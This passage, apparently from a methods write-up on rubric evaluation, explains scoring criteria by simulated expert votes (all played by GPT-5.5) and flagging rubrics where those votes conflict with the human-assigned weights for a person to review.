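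A criterion with four votes out of five gets (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that could be compared, the panel tended to consider the higher-weighted criteria less essential. GPT-5.5 played all five experts, so the human authors may have been right in some of those cases. The check still takes little enough effort to run on any weighted rubric, and a person can then review the criteria whose votes and weights conflict.
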